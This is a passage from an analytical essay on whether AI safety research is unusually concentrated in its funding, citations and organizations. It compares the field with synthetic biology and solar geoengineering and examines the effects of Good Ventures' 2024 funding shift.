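Raimbault, Cointet and Joly (2016), in *Mapping the Emergence of Synthetic Biology*, come closest to measuring how concentrated citations are among people. They picked 30 of 11,348 authors, about 0.3 percent, by multiplying each author's citation impact by their centrality in the collaboration network. Those 30 had co-written 77 of the 100 articles that the field cited most.

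That result is partly circular, though perhaps not wholly, because highly cited articles helped the 30 get onto the list. Raimbault and colleagues calculated impact from publications in their corpus, and they report that only 48 of the 100 most cited works belonged to it. If the 48 and the 77 were counted from the same hundred works, at least 29 of the 77 articles played no part in the selection. The 77 out of 100 is a share of articles, not of citations, so it can't be compared with the frontier labs' share in AI safety.

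The choice of corpus matters as much here as in AI safety. Shapira and colleagues ran four published definitions of synthetic biology on the same database for the same years. The narrowest found 2,384 articles and the broadest 18,174. The broadest, from Hu and Rousseau's *From a word to a world* (2015), includes older subjects such as protein engineering. Hu and Rousseau rank China second after the United States, while Shapira and colleagues rank it fourth, also behind Britain and Germany. The extra subjects are a likelier reason for this difference than the slightly different years the two studies cover.

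### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for instance by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. Many people oppose even researching it. Interest grew after the chemist Paul Crutzen published an essay on the idea in 2006.

Belter and Seidel (2013), in *A bibliometric analysis of climate engineering research*, collected 750 articles from 1988 to 2011 by 1,904 authors. The most prolific author was an author on 39 of them, or about 5 percent. Climate engineering also includes removing carbon dioxide from the air, and only about a quarter of the articles they could sort by topic dealt with sunlight or miscellaneous methods. They did not clean the author names, so the count of 39 is approximate. They don't report organizations' shares.

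Oldham, Szerszynski and colleagues (2014) counted the solar research separately in *Mapping the landscape of climate engineering*. They found 193 publications up to 2013, with 401 authors at about 148 organizations. The US National Center for Atmospheric Research appeared on 21 of the publications (11 percent), the Max Planck Institute on 17 (9 percent) and Rutgers University on 16 (8 percent). Together the three appeared on at most 28 percent.

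The American center also published the most on climate engineering as a whole, but its 30 of 825 publications made up less than 4 percent of the total. Its share of the narrow field was three times as high.

Ken Caldeira of the Carnegie Institution was the most prolific author on solar geoengineering, but Oldham and colleagues don't say how many of the 193 publications were his. They had information on funders for only 34 percent of their records from 2008 onwards. Public agencies led the ranking of funders, with the US National Science Foundation first, but the study doesn't give each funder's share. Neither study measures how concentrated the citations are.

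Funding is better documented. Necheles, Burns and colleagues, in *Funding for solar geoengineering from 2008 to 2018*, listed projects that had received at least $100,000. Annual funding rose from a little over $1 million to a little over $8 million. Their list leaves out unpaid work, and one researcher told them that he worked on a well-known climate modelling project only on nights and weekends.

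SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026) brings the total to $267 million through 2025. SRM360 is a non-profit that publishes information about the subject. Its totals for most funders include future commitments, so the table subtracts money committed for 2026 and later.

| Funder | Millions of dollars through 2025 | Share of all funding | Share of philanthropic funding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
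| Investors in Stardust Solutions | 75.0 | 28% | – |
| US government | 26.1 | 10% | – |
| Australian government | 22.6 | 8% | – |
| Simons Foundation | 20.6 | 8% | 20% |
| Coefficient Giving | 15.7 | 6% | 15% |
| Quadrature Climate Foundation | 15.3 | 6% | 15% |
| British government | 14.9 | 6% | – |

Stardust is a company that hopes to profit from the technology. A group of firms invested in it, so the 28 percent doesn't show dependence on one source the way a single foundation's share would.

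The effective number of philanthropic donors in solar geoengineering is between about seven and twelve, depending on how much each of the smaller donors gave, compared with 1.8 in AI safety in 2025. Coefficient Giving is also one of the three largest philanthropic donors in solar geoengineering, but the other two are about the same size.

When SRM360 knows how much a project received but not how much each funder gave, it divides the money equally among the funders, according to the methods page of its *SRM Funding Tracker*. This makes funders look more equal than they are. The tracker also omits organizations that devote only a small part of their work to solar geoengineering, and SRM360 calls its total conservative.

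As in AI safety, a funder's share in any one year depends on when grants are counted. The Heinrich Böll Foundation (2026), a German foundation critical of geoengineering, put spending at over $60 million in 2025 and reported that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had funded more than $55 million of research that year. If the second figure is part of the first, one agency supplied about nine tenths of the year's money. SRM360 credits the whole British government with only $14.9 million through 2025 and another $49.3 million from 2026 onwards. The most likely explanation is that one tally counts awards when the agency makes them and the other when it pays them.

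### Early molecular biology

In the 1930s the Rockefeller Foundation began paying for research that applied physics and chemistry to living things. Warren Weaver, who ran its natural science programme, called this work "molecular biology" in a 1938 report, and the field still uses the name. Molecular biology, as a young field with one rich patron, looks like the closest historical parallel to AI safety.

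Historians have disagreed about how much the foundation mattered. Robert Kohler stressed Weaver's active part in building the field, while Pnina Abir-Am argued that Weaver's programme had received too much credit. They disagree mostly about influence, and their debate doesn't give a percentage to compare with Coefficient Giving's.

The funder's share of the field's funding would be hard to calculate even with complete accounts, because the funder named the field. Suppose a foundation gives $1 million to projects that it calls molecular biology. If the field consists of only those projects, and they cost $1.5 million in all, the foundation paid two thirds of the field's costs. If the field also includes every laboratory whose work later contributed to molecular biology, bringing the total to $10 million, the foundation paid a tenth. Few people in 1935 could have said which laboratories those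 were. Shares of authorship and citations are hard to calculate for the same reason, so there is no figure from this case to use in the comparison.

### What happens to concentration as a field grows

Luís Bettencourt, David Kaiser and their co-authors have produced the most detailed relevant studies of how new fields develop. In *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (2008), they used models from epidemiology to describe growth in the number of authors, treating a research topic as something that spreads between people much as an infection does.

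*Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, 2009) examines who works with whom in eight fields, including string theory, quantum computing and bird flu research. A new field typically starts as small, scattered groups. As it grows, the groups begin to write papers together, until most authors belong to one connected network. Cold fusion, included as an example of failed science, never reached that stage despite hundreds of publications.

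Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, give a formula for the growth of collaboration. If N is the number of authors so far, the number of co-authorship links is

links = c × N^a

where c and a differ from field to field. When a is above 1, links increase faster than authors. In quantum computing a is 1.22, so a tenfold increase in authors multiplies the average number of links per author by 10^0.22, or about 1.7. The connected network appeared at very different sizes, from 18 authors in bird flu research to 6,285 in sustainability science.

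These results measure how connected researchers are, and a field can become more connected without becoming more concentrated. If ten separate groups had each written ten papers, nine joint papers could link all the groups into a chain. The largest connected network would grow from a tenth of the authors to all of them, while each group's share of the papers would stay close to 10 percent.

A leading organization keeps its share of a field's papers only if it grows as fast as the field. If a field goes from 100 papers a year to 1,000 and its leading institute goes from 10 to 40, the institute's share falls from 10 percent to 4 percent. Few institutes can hire fast enough to keep up, while newcomers can arrive from hundreds of universities at once. The leading organizations' share of papers should therefore usually fall as a field ages, and the declining share of safety organizations at the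 large machine learning conferences fits this pattern.

Raimbault and colleagues found that 89 percent of authors who published in synthetic biology in 2004 had never published in the field before. In 2014 the figure was still 70 percent. The largest connected network held 51 percent of the field's authors in 2015, compared with about 80 percent in other life sciences. Belter and Seidel found that the largest network in climate engineering held 54 percent. Both fields still had many groups that didn't work together. Neither study gives the leading organization's share at two dates, so the expected fall in that share remains an inference for both fields.

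Funding need not follow the same path, because a funder can multiply its grants in a single year. An early funder can also remain important long after others arrive. DARPA was among the first to support synthetic biology, in the early 2000s, and a decade later the number of articles acknowledging its support was growing faster than for nearly all the other leading funders.

The main source of money for solar geoengineering has already changed. SRM360 found in an earlier analysis that governments provided most of the money in the 2010s and that philanthropies have contributed more since 2020. Stardust raised $60 million in 2025, on top of an earlier $15 million. Its $75 million reduced every other funder's share of the cumulative total by 28 percent, even though none of them gave less. A foundation that entered a field on the same scale could raise concentration just as suddenly, however old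 the field was.

### How to fix a field's age

Comparing fields at the same age requires a starting date for each, and people disagree about those dates. Synthetic biology could date from Stéphane Leduc's 1912 book of that title, the experiments of 2000, or the first big conference in 2004. Climate engineering could date from a 1971 article or Crutzen's 2006 essay. AI safety has at least two possible starting dates, the founding of Yudkowsky's institute in 2000 and the first large grants in 2015.

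One way to avoid arguing over when a field began is to count from the first year it published more than 100 papers. Under that rule, synthetic biology starts in 2007 by Oldham and colleagues' count, climate engineering in 2009 or 2010, and AI safety at the large machine learning conferences in 2023. But the start year depends on which publications are counted. The broader search by Shapira and colleagues found about 170 synthetic biology publications a year between 2000 and 2005, which moves that field's start back by at least two years.

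Bettencourt and Kaiser measure a field's age by its number of authors rather than its founding date. They found that the number of papers in a field has a simple relationship to the number of authors, even when growth from year to year is irregular. Solar geoengineering had 401 authors by 2013, and synthetic biology had 2,934 by 2011. Roytburg and Miller's corpus of AI safety and ethics papers has 20,690 authors. By this measure, solar geoengineering in 2013 was much younger than AI safety is now.

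Comparing fields of different sizes can easily mislead. Suppose that in every young field the leading organization has 12 percent of the papers when there are 400 authors and 5 percent when there are 4,000. Comparing AI safety at 4,000 authors with another field at 400 would then make AI safety look less than half as concentrated, even though the two fields are developing identically.

Raimbault and colleagues compared the connectedness of synthetic biology with that of research on zebrafish and on the BRCA breast cancer genes when each field had the same number of authors. Synthetic biology was still less connected, so its smaller size could not explain the gap.

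Measuring a field's age by its number of authors has faults too. A field looks older if the corpus is broad or if its papers are usually written by large teams, because both raise the author count. The measure also doesn't correct for changes over calendar time, such as Chinese universities publishing far more now than they did in 2005. It is sensible to choose the measure of age before looking at the concentration figures, then repeat the comparison with the earliest and latest founding dates that anyone seriously defends. If AI safety looks unusual with only one of those dates, the result depends on the choice of date.

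### AI safety beside the other fields

An asterisk in the table marks every figure measured by a different method from the AI safety figure in the same row. Molecular biology has no column because all its cells would be empty.

| Measure | AI safety | Synthetic biology | Solar geoengineering | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main corpus | 2,328 conference papers, 2019–2026 | 8,064 publications, 2000–2015* | 193 publications up to 2013* | Type of publication and size |
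| Most prolific author | 16% of articles on alignment theory, up to 2022 | No share published | 5% of climate engineering articles, 1988–2011* | Forum posts count only in AI safety; the solar figure covers a wider topic |
| Leading organization | On about 5% of papers | No share published | On 11% of publications* | The AI safety search covers only listed organizations |
| Leading country (United States) | 21% of articles, 2019–2024 | 42% of publications* | 49% of climate engineering articles* | Database, period and breadth of topic |
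| Citations | Frontier labs receive perhaps a quarter to a half | 30 people co-wrote 77 of the 100 most cited articles* | No figure | Different units |
| Most thanked funder | Open Philanthropy, 5% of papers | NIH, 18% of articles* | No share published | The AI safety search covers only listed funders |
| Largest philanthropy's share of philanthropic money | 72% in 2025 | No figure | 20%, 2007–2025* | One year against 19 |
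| Largest single funder's share of a wider total | Coefficient Giving, perhaps a quarter to a half | DARPA, 60% of US public money* | US government, 10%* | Which money counts |

Only the comparison of philanthropic money clearly holds. To match Coefficient Giving's 72 percent, the Simons Foundation would need to have given $189 million more than SRM360 recorded, and SRM360 would need to have missed no other philanthropy's gifts. That is nearly twice the $102 million of philanthropic money on record. Matching the 54 percent expected for AI safety in 2026 would require $75 million more than SRM360 recorded.

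The different periods don't explain the gap either. Philanthropies have already committed $101 million to solar geoengineering for 2026 and later, and the largest share, 34 percent, comes from the Quadrature Climate Foundation. AI safety depends more on one philanthropy than solar geoengineering does. But one comparison can't show that AI safety is unusual among young fields, since solar geoengineering might be the unusual one.

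In both AI safety and synthetic biology, a major funder's share of the money far exceeds its share of acknowledgements, though this comparison is looser than the first. Coefficient Giving supplies most of the philanthropic money in AI safety, but few conference papers acknowledge it. DARPA supplied most of the American public money in synthetic biology without reaching the top five in acknowledgements. The NIH's 18 percent and Open Philanthropy's 5 percent aren't directly comparable, because the conference tracker searched only for funders on its list.

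The leading organization's share is 5 percent in AI safety and 11 percent in solar geoengineering, which suggests that AI safety is less concentrated. But the AI safety corpus is twelve times as large, and the leader's share tends to fall as a field grows. A fairer comparison would use only the 215 safety papers that the tracker counts up to the end of 2023, which is close to the 193 in solar geoengineering. The tracker's labelled papers are public, so someone could calculate the leading organization's share of those 215, after adding the universities that the tracker didn't search for.

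The figures in the rows on authors and citations can't be compared. Those in the row on countries all use whole counting, but comparing them is still difficult because ETO, the source of the AI safety figure, lacks affiliations for some articles and covers a period about a decade later than the others, after the rise in Chinese research.

### The calculation that would settle it

A fair comparison would measure AI safety and other young fields in the same way and at the same stage of growth. Most of the work would be assembling the data.

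1. Take all the fields from one database. Add preprints and organizations' own web publications for every field, not only for AI safety.
2. Write a narrow and a broad definition of each field. Have one language model apply them to titles and abstracts, and have people check a sample from each field.
3. Clean the names of authors and organizations by one procedure, and divide the credit for each paper among its authors.
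4. Put each field's papers in order of date and count the different authors so far. Stop at 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 authors, and take the latest 200 papers at each stop.
5. Calculate the leading organization's share and the effective number of organizations for each set of 200. Do the same for citations received within two years, using samples with equal numbers of papers and citations.
6. For funding, spread each grant over the years it covers. Calculate the largest funder's share of philanthropic money and of all money, with the same rule for company spending in every field.

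The result would be a curve for each field, showing how its concentration changes as it gains authors. AI safety would count as unusually concentrated if its curve lay above the others under both definitions. If its curve lay among the others, the field's youth and size would be enough to explain its concentration.

The number of comparison fields matters because if AI safety and three other fields all developed by the same process, AI safety would still be the most concentrated one time in four. With k comparison fields, the chance is 1/(k + 1). Using the nine fields in Bettencourt and Kaiser's study, plus synthetic biology and solar geoengineering, would lower it to one in twelve. That estimate is slightly too low, because one of the nine, carbon nanotubes, is part of another, nanotechnology. Lowering the chance to one in 20 would take 19 separate comparison fields.

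## Whether a large share means control over what is studied

People who worry about concentration in AI safety usually care less about the shares themselves than about what might follow from them. Their argument has five steps:

1. A few funders and companies hold a large share of the field's money and citations.
2. That share is larger than is normal for a field of this size and age.
3. Anyone with such a share can influence which topics researchers study.
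4. These funders and companies do influence them.
5. The field studies a narrower range of topics as a result.

The first step is true of philanthropic money, since one funder supplied about 72 percent of it in 2025, and is probably true of citations. The second step has some support for philanthropic money but very little for anything else. The other three steps need their own evidence.

A large funder's influence over what is studied depends heavily on whether the people it rejects can find money elsewhere. Suppose 100 researchers apply for grants, and 40 of them want to study interpretability. The largest funder likes the subject, so it supports 30 of those 40 and 10 of the other 60. Three quarters of its grantees then study interpretability, although nobody changed topic to please it. If the 60 people it turned down find other funding, interpretability's share of the field stays at 40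 percent. If they leave the field, that share rises to 75 percent.

### What Good Ventures dropped in 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of sub-causes, which made up less than 5 percent of its annual grants, and would not expand into new causes in the near term. This is the closest thing the field has to a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for some groups and not others without a researcher arranging it. It is imperfect because Good Ventures chose which sub-causes to drop.

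Neither foundation published a list, but Todd drew up his own for AI safety. It included many Republican-leaning think tanks, outreach to high-school students, "post-alignment" questions such as whether AI systems could be sentient, and the rationality community, a movement devoted to better reasoning whose members run the forum LessWrong. He also listed other work that Good Ventures wasn't funding, but some of those gaps had little to do with its preferences. Foundations can't contribute to political campaigns, for example, and many think tanks outside the United States don't want to appear under American influence.

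Dustin Moskovitz explained the decision in replies to *An update from Good Ventures*, a discussion thread among effective altruists. He thought the dropped areas were generally valuable, but he felt responsible for every grantee and couldn't know them all. The cuts were in areas where he had low conviction and expected the most "pain". He also didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough. At least in these areas, the donors' own views limited what full-time grantmakers could fund.

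Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, replied that the policy was a blacklist of "specific methods, associations or conclusions", and not really a choice of topics. Lightcone could no longer get a grant, even though it works on AI safety, which Good Ventures still supported. Moskovitz answered that he had needed to set the policy in broad terms. If Habryka is right, counting topics would miss part of the funder's influence, since two groups studying the same question could get different funding decisions because of the people they associate with.

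By October 2025 Good Ventures had relaxed this decision and was willing to consider research on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work.

### What happened to the groups that lost money

A few months after the announcement, a forum user asked *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* The replies, together with Todd's article, give a rough picture of late 2024. Several of the groups work on animal welfare, which the withdrawal also affected.

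| Area | Group | Situation in late 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wild animals | Wild Animal Initiative | The Navigation Fund covers the gap through 2026 |
| Shrimp | Shrimp Welfare Project | The Navigation Fund covers the gap through 2026 |
| Insects | Rethink Priorities | The Navigation Fund supports the work through 2026 |
| Digital sentience | Rethink Priorities | Some new money, no long-term commitments |
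| High-school outreach | Leaf | Short of money, no replacement known |
| Rationality community | Lightcone | Major shortfall |

The animal groups were the most successful at replacing their lost funding, but they mostly exchanged one large donor for another. Open Philanthropy had provided 80 to 90 percent of the Shrimp Welfare Project's funding, and a single fund then agreed to make up the loss. The groups closer to AI were less successful at replacing theirs.

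The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) did step in for AI safety, giving more than $19 million in its 2024 round against an initial target of $5–15 million. Todd estimated that projects outside Good Ventures' scope still had to look 1.5 to 3 times more cost-effective to get funded. He guessed that these groups could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic capital. SFF has also become a less independent alternative, because Moskovitz now funds part of its main grant round.

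This is good evidence that one donor can make a topic much harder to work on. It is less clear whether one donor can end a topic. No published study seems to have followed what the dropped groups produced afterwards, and the conference data would barely show a change, since they contain only 27 papers on agent foundations and little or nothing on school outreach or think tanks. Work on agent foundations would have declined somewhat anyway. Delaney and colleagues note that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long the main home of agent foundations, moved away from the subject because it had become pessimistic about getting results in time.

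### The funder's position

Coefficient Giving's staff point out that it declines the vast majority of the opportunities it sees. Sometimes it lacks the staff to assess a project or another donor is a better fit, so a rejection alone is weak evidence of what the funder thinks of a topic. It also supports people who disagree with it, and its grantees often advocate opposing policies.

Coefficient Giving does not defend its large share of funding. It wrote in 2025 that other donors could "correct our blind spots and make new bets". As an example, it said it had been slow to act on its view that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive, and was glad that a smaller fund had supported such research in the meantime. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* describes 2024 as the year the organisation began to help other donors on a large scale.

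Coefficient Giving also says it can typically offer those donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants in AI safety. This figure comes from an appeal for donors, so it may be too high, but it is close to Todd's estimate. If money went wherever it did the most good, both ratios would be near one. The funder itself is therefore saying that its main donor's limits leave good work unfunded.

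Smaller donors have more influence than their totals suggest, because many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from one source. If a group accepts no more than half its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar from another donor lets it accept one more from Good Ventures. A small donor who withdraws $100,000 could therefore cost the group $200,000.

Habryka says Open Philanthropy's staff discouraged him from working on SFF and on Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to bring in new donors. Another participant in the thread thought it natural for Jaan Tallinn to pay for the programmes, since they distributed his money. Moskovitz said he was sorry if the staff had dissuaded Habryka, and that he too wanted more funders.

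Rejections also show only part of a donor's influence. Staff have said that promising right-of-center projects on AI policy are scarcer than money for them. That may well be true, but the largest donor's preferences could be one cause of the scarcity, because people are less likely to start a project they think it won't consider.

### What companies and universities study

The case against the labs rests mainly on *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. Strauss and colleagues searched the generative AI papers of five companies and six universities for words connected with high-risk uses and effects of deployed systems. They found these words in 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers (4 percent) and 217 of the universities' 3,578 (6 percent). They concluded that the companies "severely neglect" these risks.

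A gap of two percentage points is small. At the universities' rate, the five companies would have published about 93 of these papers instead of 67, a difference of 26 papers in a little over five years. The published counts also allow a comparison by subject:

| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
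| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 16 | 8 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

The whole gap between the companies and the universities comes from medicine and misinformation. Without those two subjects, the companies' rate is slightly higher, at 35 papers per thousand compared with the universities' 32. Several of the universities have medical schools, and the search terms for medicine included "hospital" and "clinician", so the difference in medicine can be explained without commercial motives.

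In some areas, most of the papers the search found were also not safety research. Only 18 percent of the finance papers and 26 percent of the medical ones qualified. A paper on using a language model to summarize financial news could count as attention to a high-risk area.

Both groups published little, which is more worrying than the difference between them. According to Strauss and colleagues, none of the papers on behaviour covered addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them, although families had already sued one company over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Strauss and colleagues also had two language models examine the papers on testing and evaluation. Only about 15 to 35 percent dealt substantively with deployed systems, and the share was similar for companies and universities.

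They attribute the neglect to commercial incentives and to a philosophy of existential risk that spread through the companies and eventually reached universities. If that is right, universities are a poor baseline, and the two-point gap understates the companies' influence. But they don't test this explanation, and one of the university centres they name, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, is older than Anthropic, so ideas could easily have spread from universities to companies instead.

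Defenders of the labs often argue that labs study what only they have access to. This makes sense for research on training the largest models, but it doesn't explain why companies publish no more than universities on how deployed systems behave, since companies have the user logs and incident reports that outsiders lack. Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity is a more plausible reason for companies to keep such findings private. Lack of access may still explain why universities don't do more research on deployment.

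### What the labs' incentives predicted

Delaney and colleagues sorted the 80 company papers they collected on technical safety, dated 2022 to mid-2024, into 11 topics. Of these papers, 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 about mechanistic interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about safety evaluations. The other seven topics had 11 papers in total, and two of them, multi-agent safety and AI control, had none. The effective number of topics was 4.2 out of 11.

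Without a matching count for universities, nobody can say whether 4.2 is low. The zeros also leave out some relevant work. DeepMind had published papers on interactions between AI systems, but they fell outside the search, sometimes because the first author worked elsewhere.

Delaney and colleagues analyzed companies' incentives by asking whether research on each topic would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Research on human feedback does well on all three, particularly usefulness, since it makes chatbots better at doing what people ask. These incentives explain interpretability research less well. It doesn't require the largest models, so academics could do much of it, yet Anthropic alone wrote about two thirds of the labs' papers on it. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this better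 than corporate incentives in general.

They also predicted that companies would have little reason to do more work on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the result, because such work could alarm customers, encourage regulation and increase legal liability. At least at Anthropic, these commercial incentives turned out to be a poor guide to what researchers would publish. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of the field's history posted on LessWrong in 2026, lists two Anthropic publications under model organisms, *Sabotage Evaluations* in October 2024 and *Agentic Misalignment* in June 2025.

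### Influence through a shared culture

People can influence what is studied without refusing a grant or vetoing a paper. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes how the field passes on its ideas. It opens with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads the forums, chooses a career because of what people discuss there, and ends up building language models at a company. By then the student has learned which problems matter from a fairly small circle of people.

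*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) links their findings to a risk of intellectual monoculture, partly because the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes that researchers share their materials publicly so that outsiders can challenge their claims.

In Hendrix's podcast interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Ahmed described some computer science professors who used FTX Future Fund grants to buy themselves out of teaching for a semester. They thought of the money as "just a grant that I got from somewhere". The grants evidently bought research time, but they are weaker evidence that the donor won the professors over, since the professors hadn't looked into its aims.

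In the same interview, the researcher Jacob Metcalf objected to the $10 million a year that he said effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend on congressional fellowships, and asked how many other views might otherwise get a hearing. To show that this spending crowds out other views, he would need evidence that other fellowships lost places or money, and he offered none. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* goes further, describing the culture that Ahmed and colleagues studied as driving much of today's research and policymaking.

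The study by Ahmed and colleagues can't support a claim that broad. It shows how a community teaches newcomers what to care about, which is a plausible way for a few people to influence many. But every research field does this to some extent, and they chose not to examine parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether AI safety does it more than other fields.

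### Whether the field has become narrower

The answer depends partly on how AI safety is defined. If it includes all research that aims to reduce harm from AI, the labs' declining interest in bias leaves a gap in the field, but if it is mainly about catastrophic risks, bias belongs to a neighbouring field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini see a tension between the broad definition and the way people in the field talk, so critics and defenders may be describing different fields.

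By a simple count of topics and organizations, the field has widened. *A genealogy of AI safety* covers 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including new organizations, papers and grants. It records 24 organizations founded in 2024, more than in any other year, many of them small specialist groups in interpretability or AI security. Theory and strategy fell from 67 percent of events in 2005–2013 (six of nine) to 6 percent since 2024 (about five of 82). By these counts, the older subjects stayed about the same size while the rest of the field grew. The counts are rough because the compiler searched recent years more thoroughly.

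The dataset also suggests that money came before research in AI control. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research about $25 million from 2021 to 2023. Redwood had a formal control agenda by 2023, after most of the money had arrived, so the funder seems to have backed a group of people who later settled on the topic. The three leading labs had no papers on control in Delaney and colleagues' sample, so a dominant philanthropy probably made the field broader in this case.

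Interpretability appears to have grown with little grant funding. The dataset has only about $1 million in itemized grants for it, while the number of papers rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. I would put little weight on this, because the dataset must be missing many grants. Its itemized grants from Open Philanthropy total $177 million over all years, less than half of what Manifund counted for 2025 alone. It also leaves out the salaries of interpretability researchers at Anthropic and other labs.

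The same gap undermines the claim in the dataset that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The government funding listed there totals about $339 million, less than Coefficient Giving's $409 million in 2025.

A better test of narrowing would use the conference tracker to compare the effective number of topics each year in equal-sized samples of papers with and without a link to the tracked organizations and funders. If the large funders and labs narrow research, the linked papers should cover fewer topics. Most safety papers at these conferences now have no visible link to the tracked organizations, so even a strong effect among the linked papers might change the whole field only slightly.

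### Other reasons for a large share

A lab or funder could have a large share without trying to control what is studied. Its work might be better, or it might have access to models that others lack. It might have started early, or early luck might have grown into a lasting lead. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
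| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | Reviewers rate the leaders' papers higher without knowing who wrote them | Blind ratings of papers on the same topic |
| Access | Outsiders publish more on a topic once a lab releases what they need | Papers before and after the release of a model or tool |
| Early entry | The lead shrinks among papers that entered a topic at the same time | Citations adjusted for each paper's place in its topic |
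| Cumulative advantage | Of two similar groups, the one that wins an early grant pulls ahead | Later funding of groups just above and below a cutoff |

Author quality probably does not fully explain the labs' citations. In AI research generally, industry teams kept their lead even over academic teams with similar citation records. Early entry does not easily explain Anthropic's citations. The company began in 2021 and still ranked first for safety citations in Strauss and colleagues' published figures, although its founders had written influential papers elsewhere.

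Access to resources matters more now than it once did. Less than a decade ago, according to Transformer, training a language model took only a handful of graphics processors, which a university lab could afford. Academics therefore had the resources to train a model like OpenAI's first GPT in 2018, but they lack the resources to train today's largest models. Google DeepMind's open release of Gemma Scope, a set of interpretability tools, in July 2024 offers one possible test of whether limited access was holding outside researchers back. If it was, their interpretability papers should have increased faster after the release than their papers on topics the tools didn't help.

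Of the possible explanations for a lab's lead, exclusive access to a model comes closest to control over what is studied, because the lab can decide who else may study the model and on what terms. Leading because its papers are better would not give a lab that power over other researchers.

SFF has already published some of the data needed to test for cumulative advantage. According to Todd, it listed the organizations that would have received more if its 2024 round had been $5 million or $10 million larger. Someone could compare how much these groups and those just above the cutoff later raised from other donors. Todd warns that SFF put less thought into its ranking at this margin. Although this makes the list less useful to donors, it helps the comparison because chance is more likely to have decided which side of the cutoff a group fell on. The comparison would need several rounds, since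 one has too few groups for a firm answer.

Comparing groups that received grants with groups that narrowly missed out could help to show whether funders change what people study. If the funded groups moved towards their funder's preferred topics and the others kept to their own, the grants probably caused the change. If neither moved, the funder was mostly choosing among people who had already decided what to work on.
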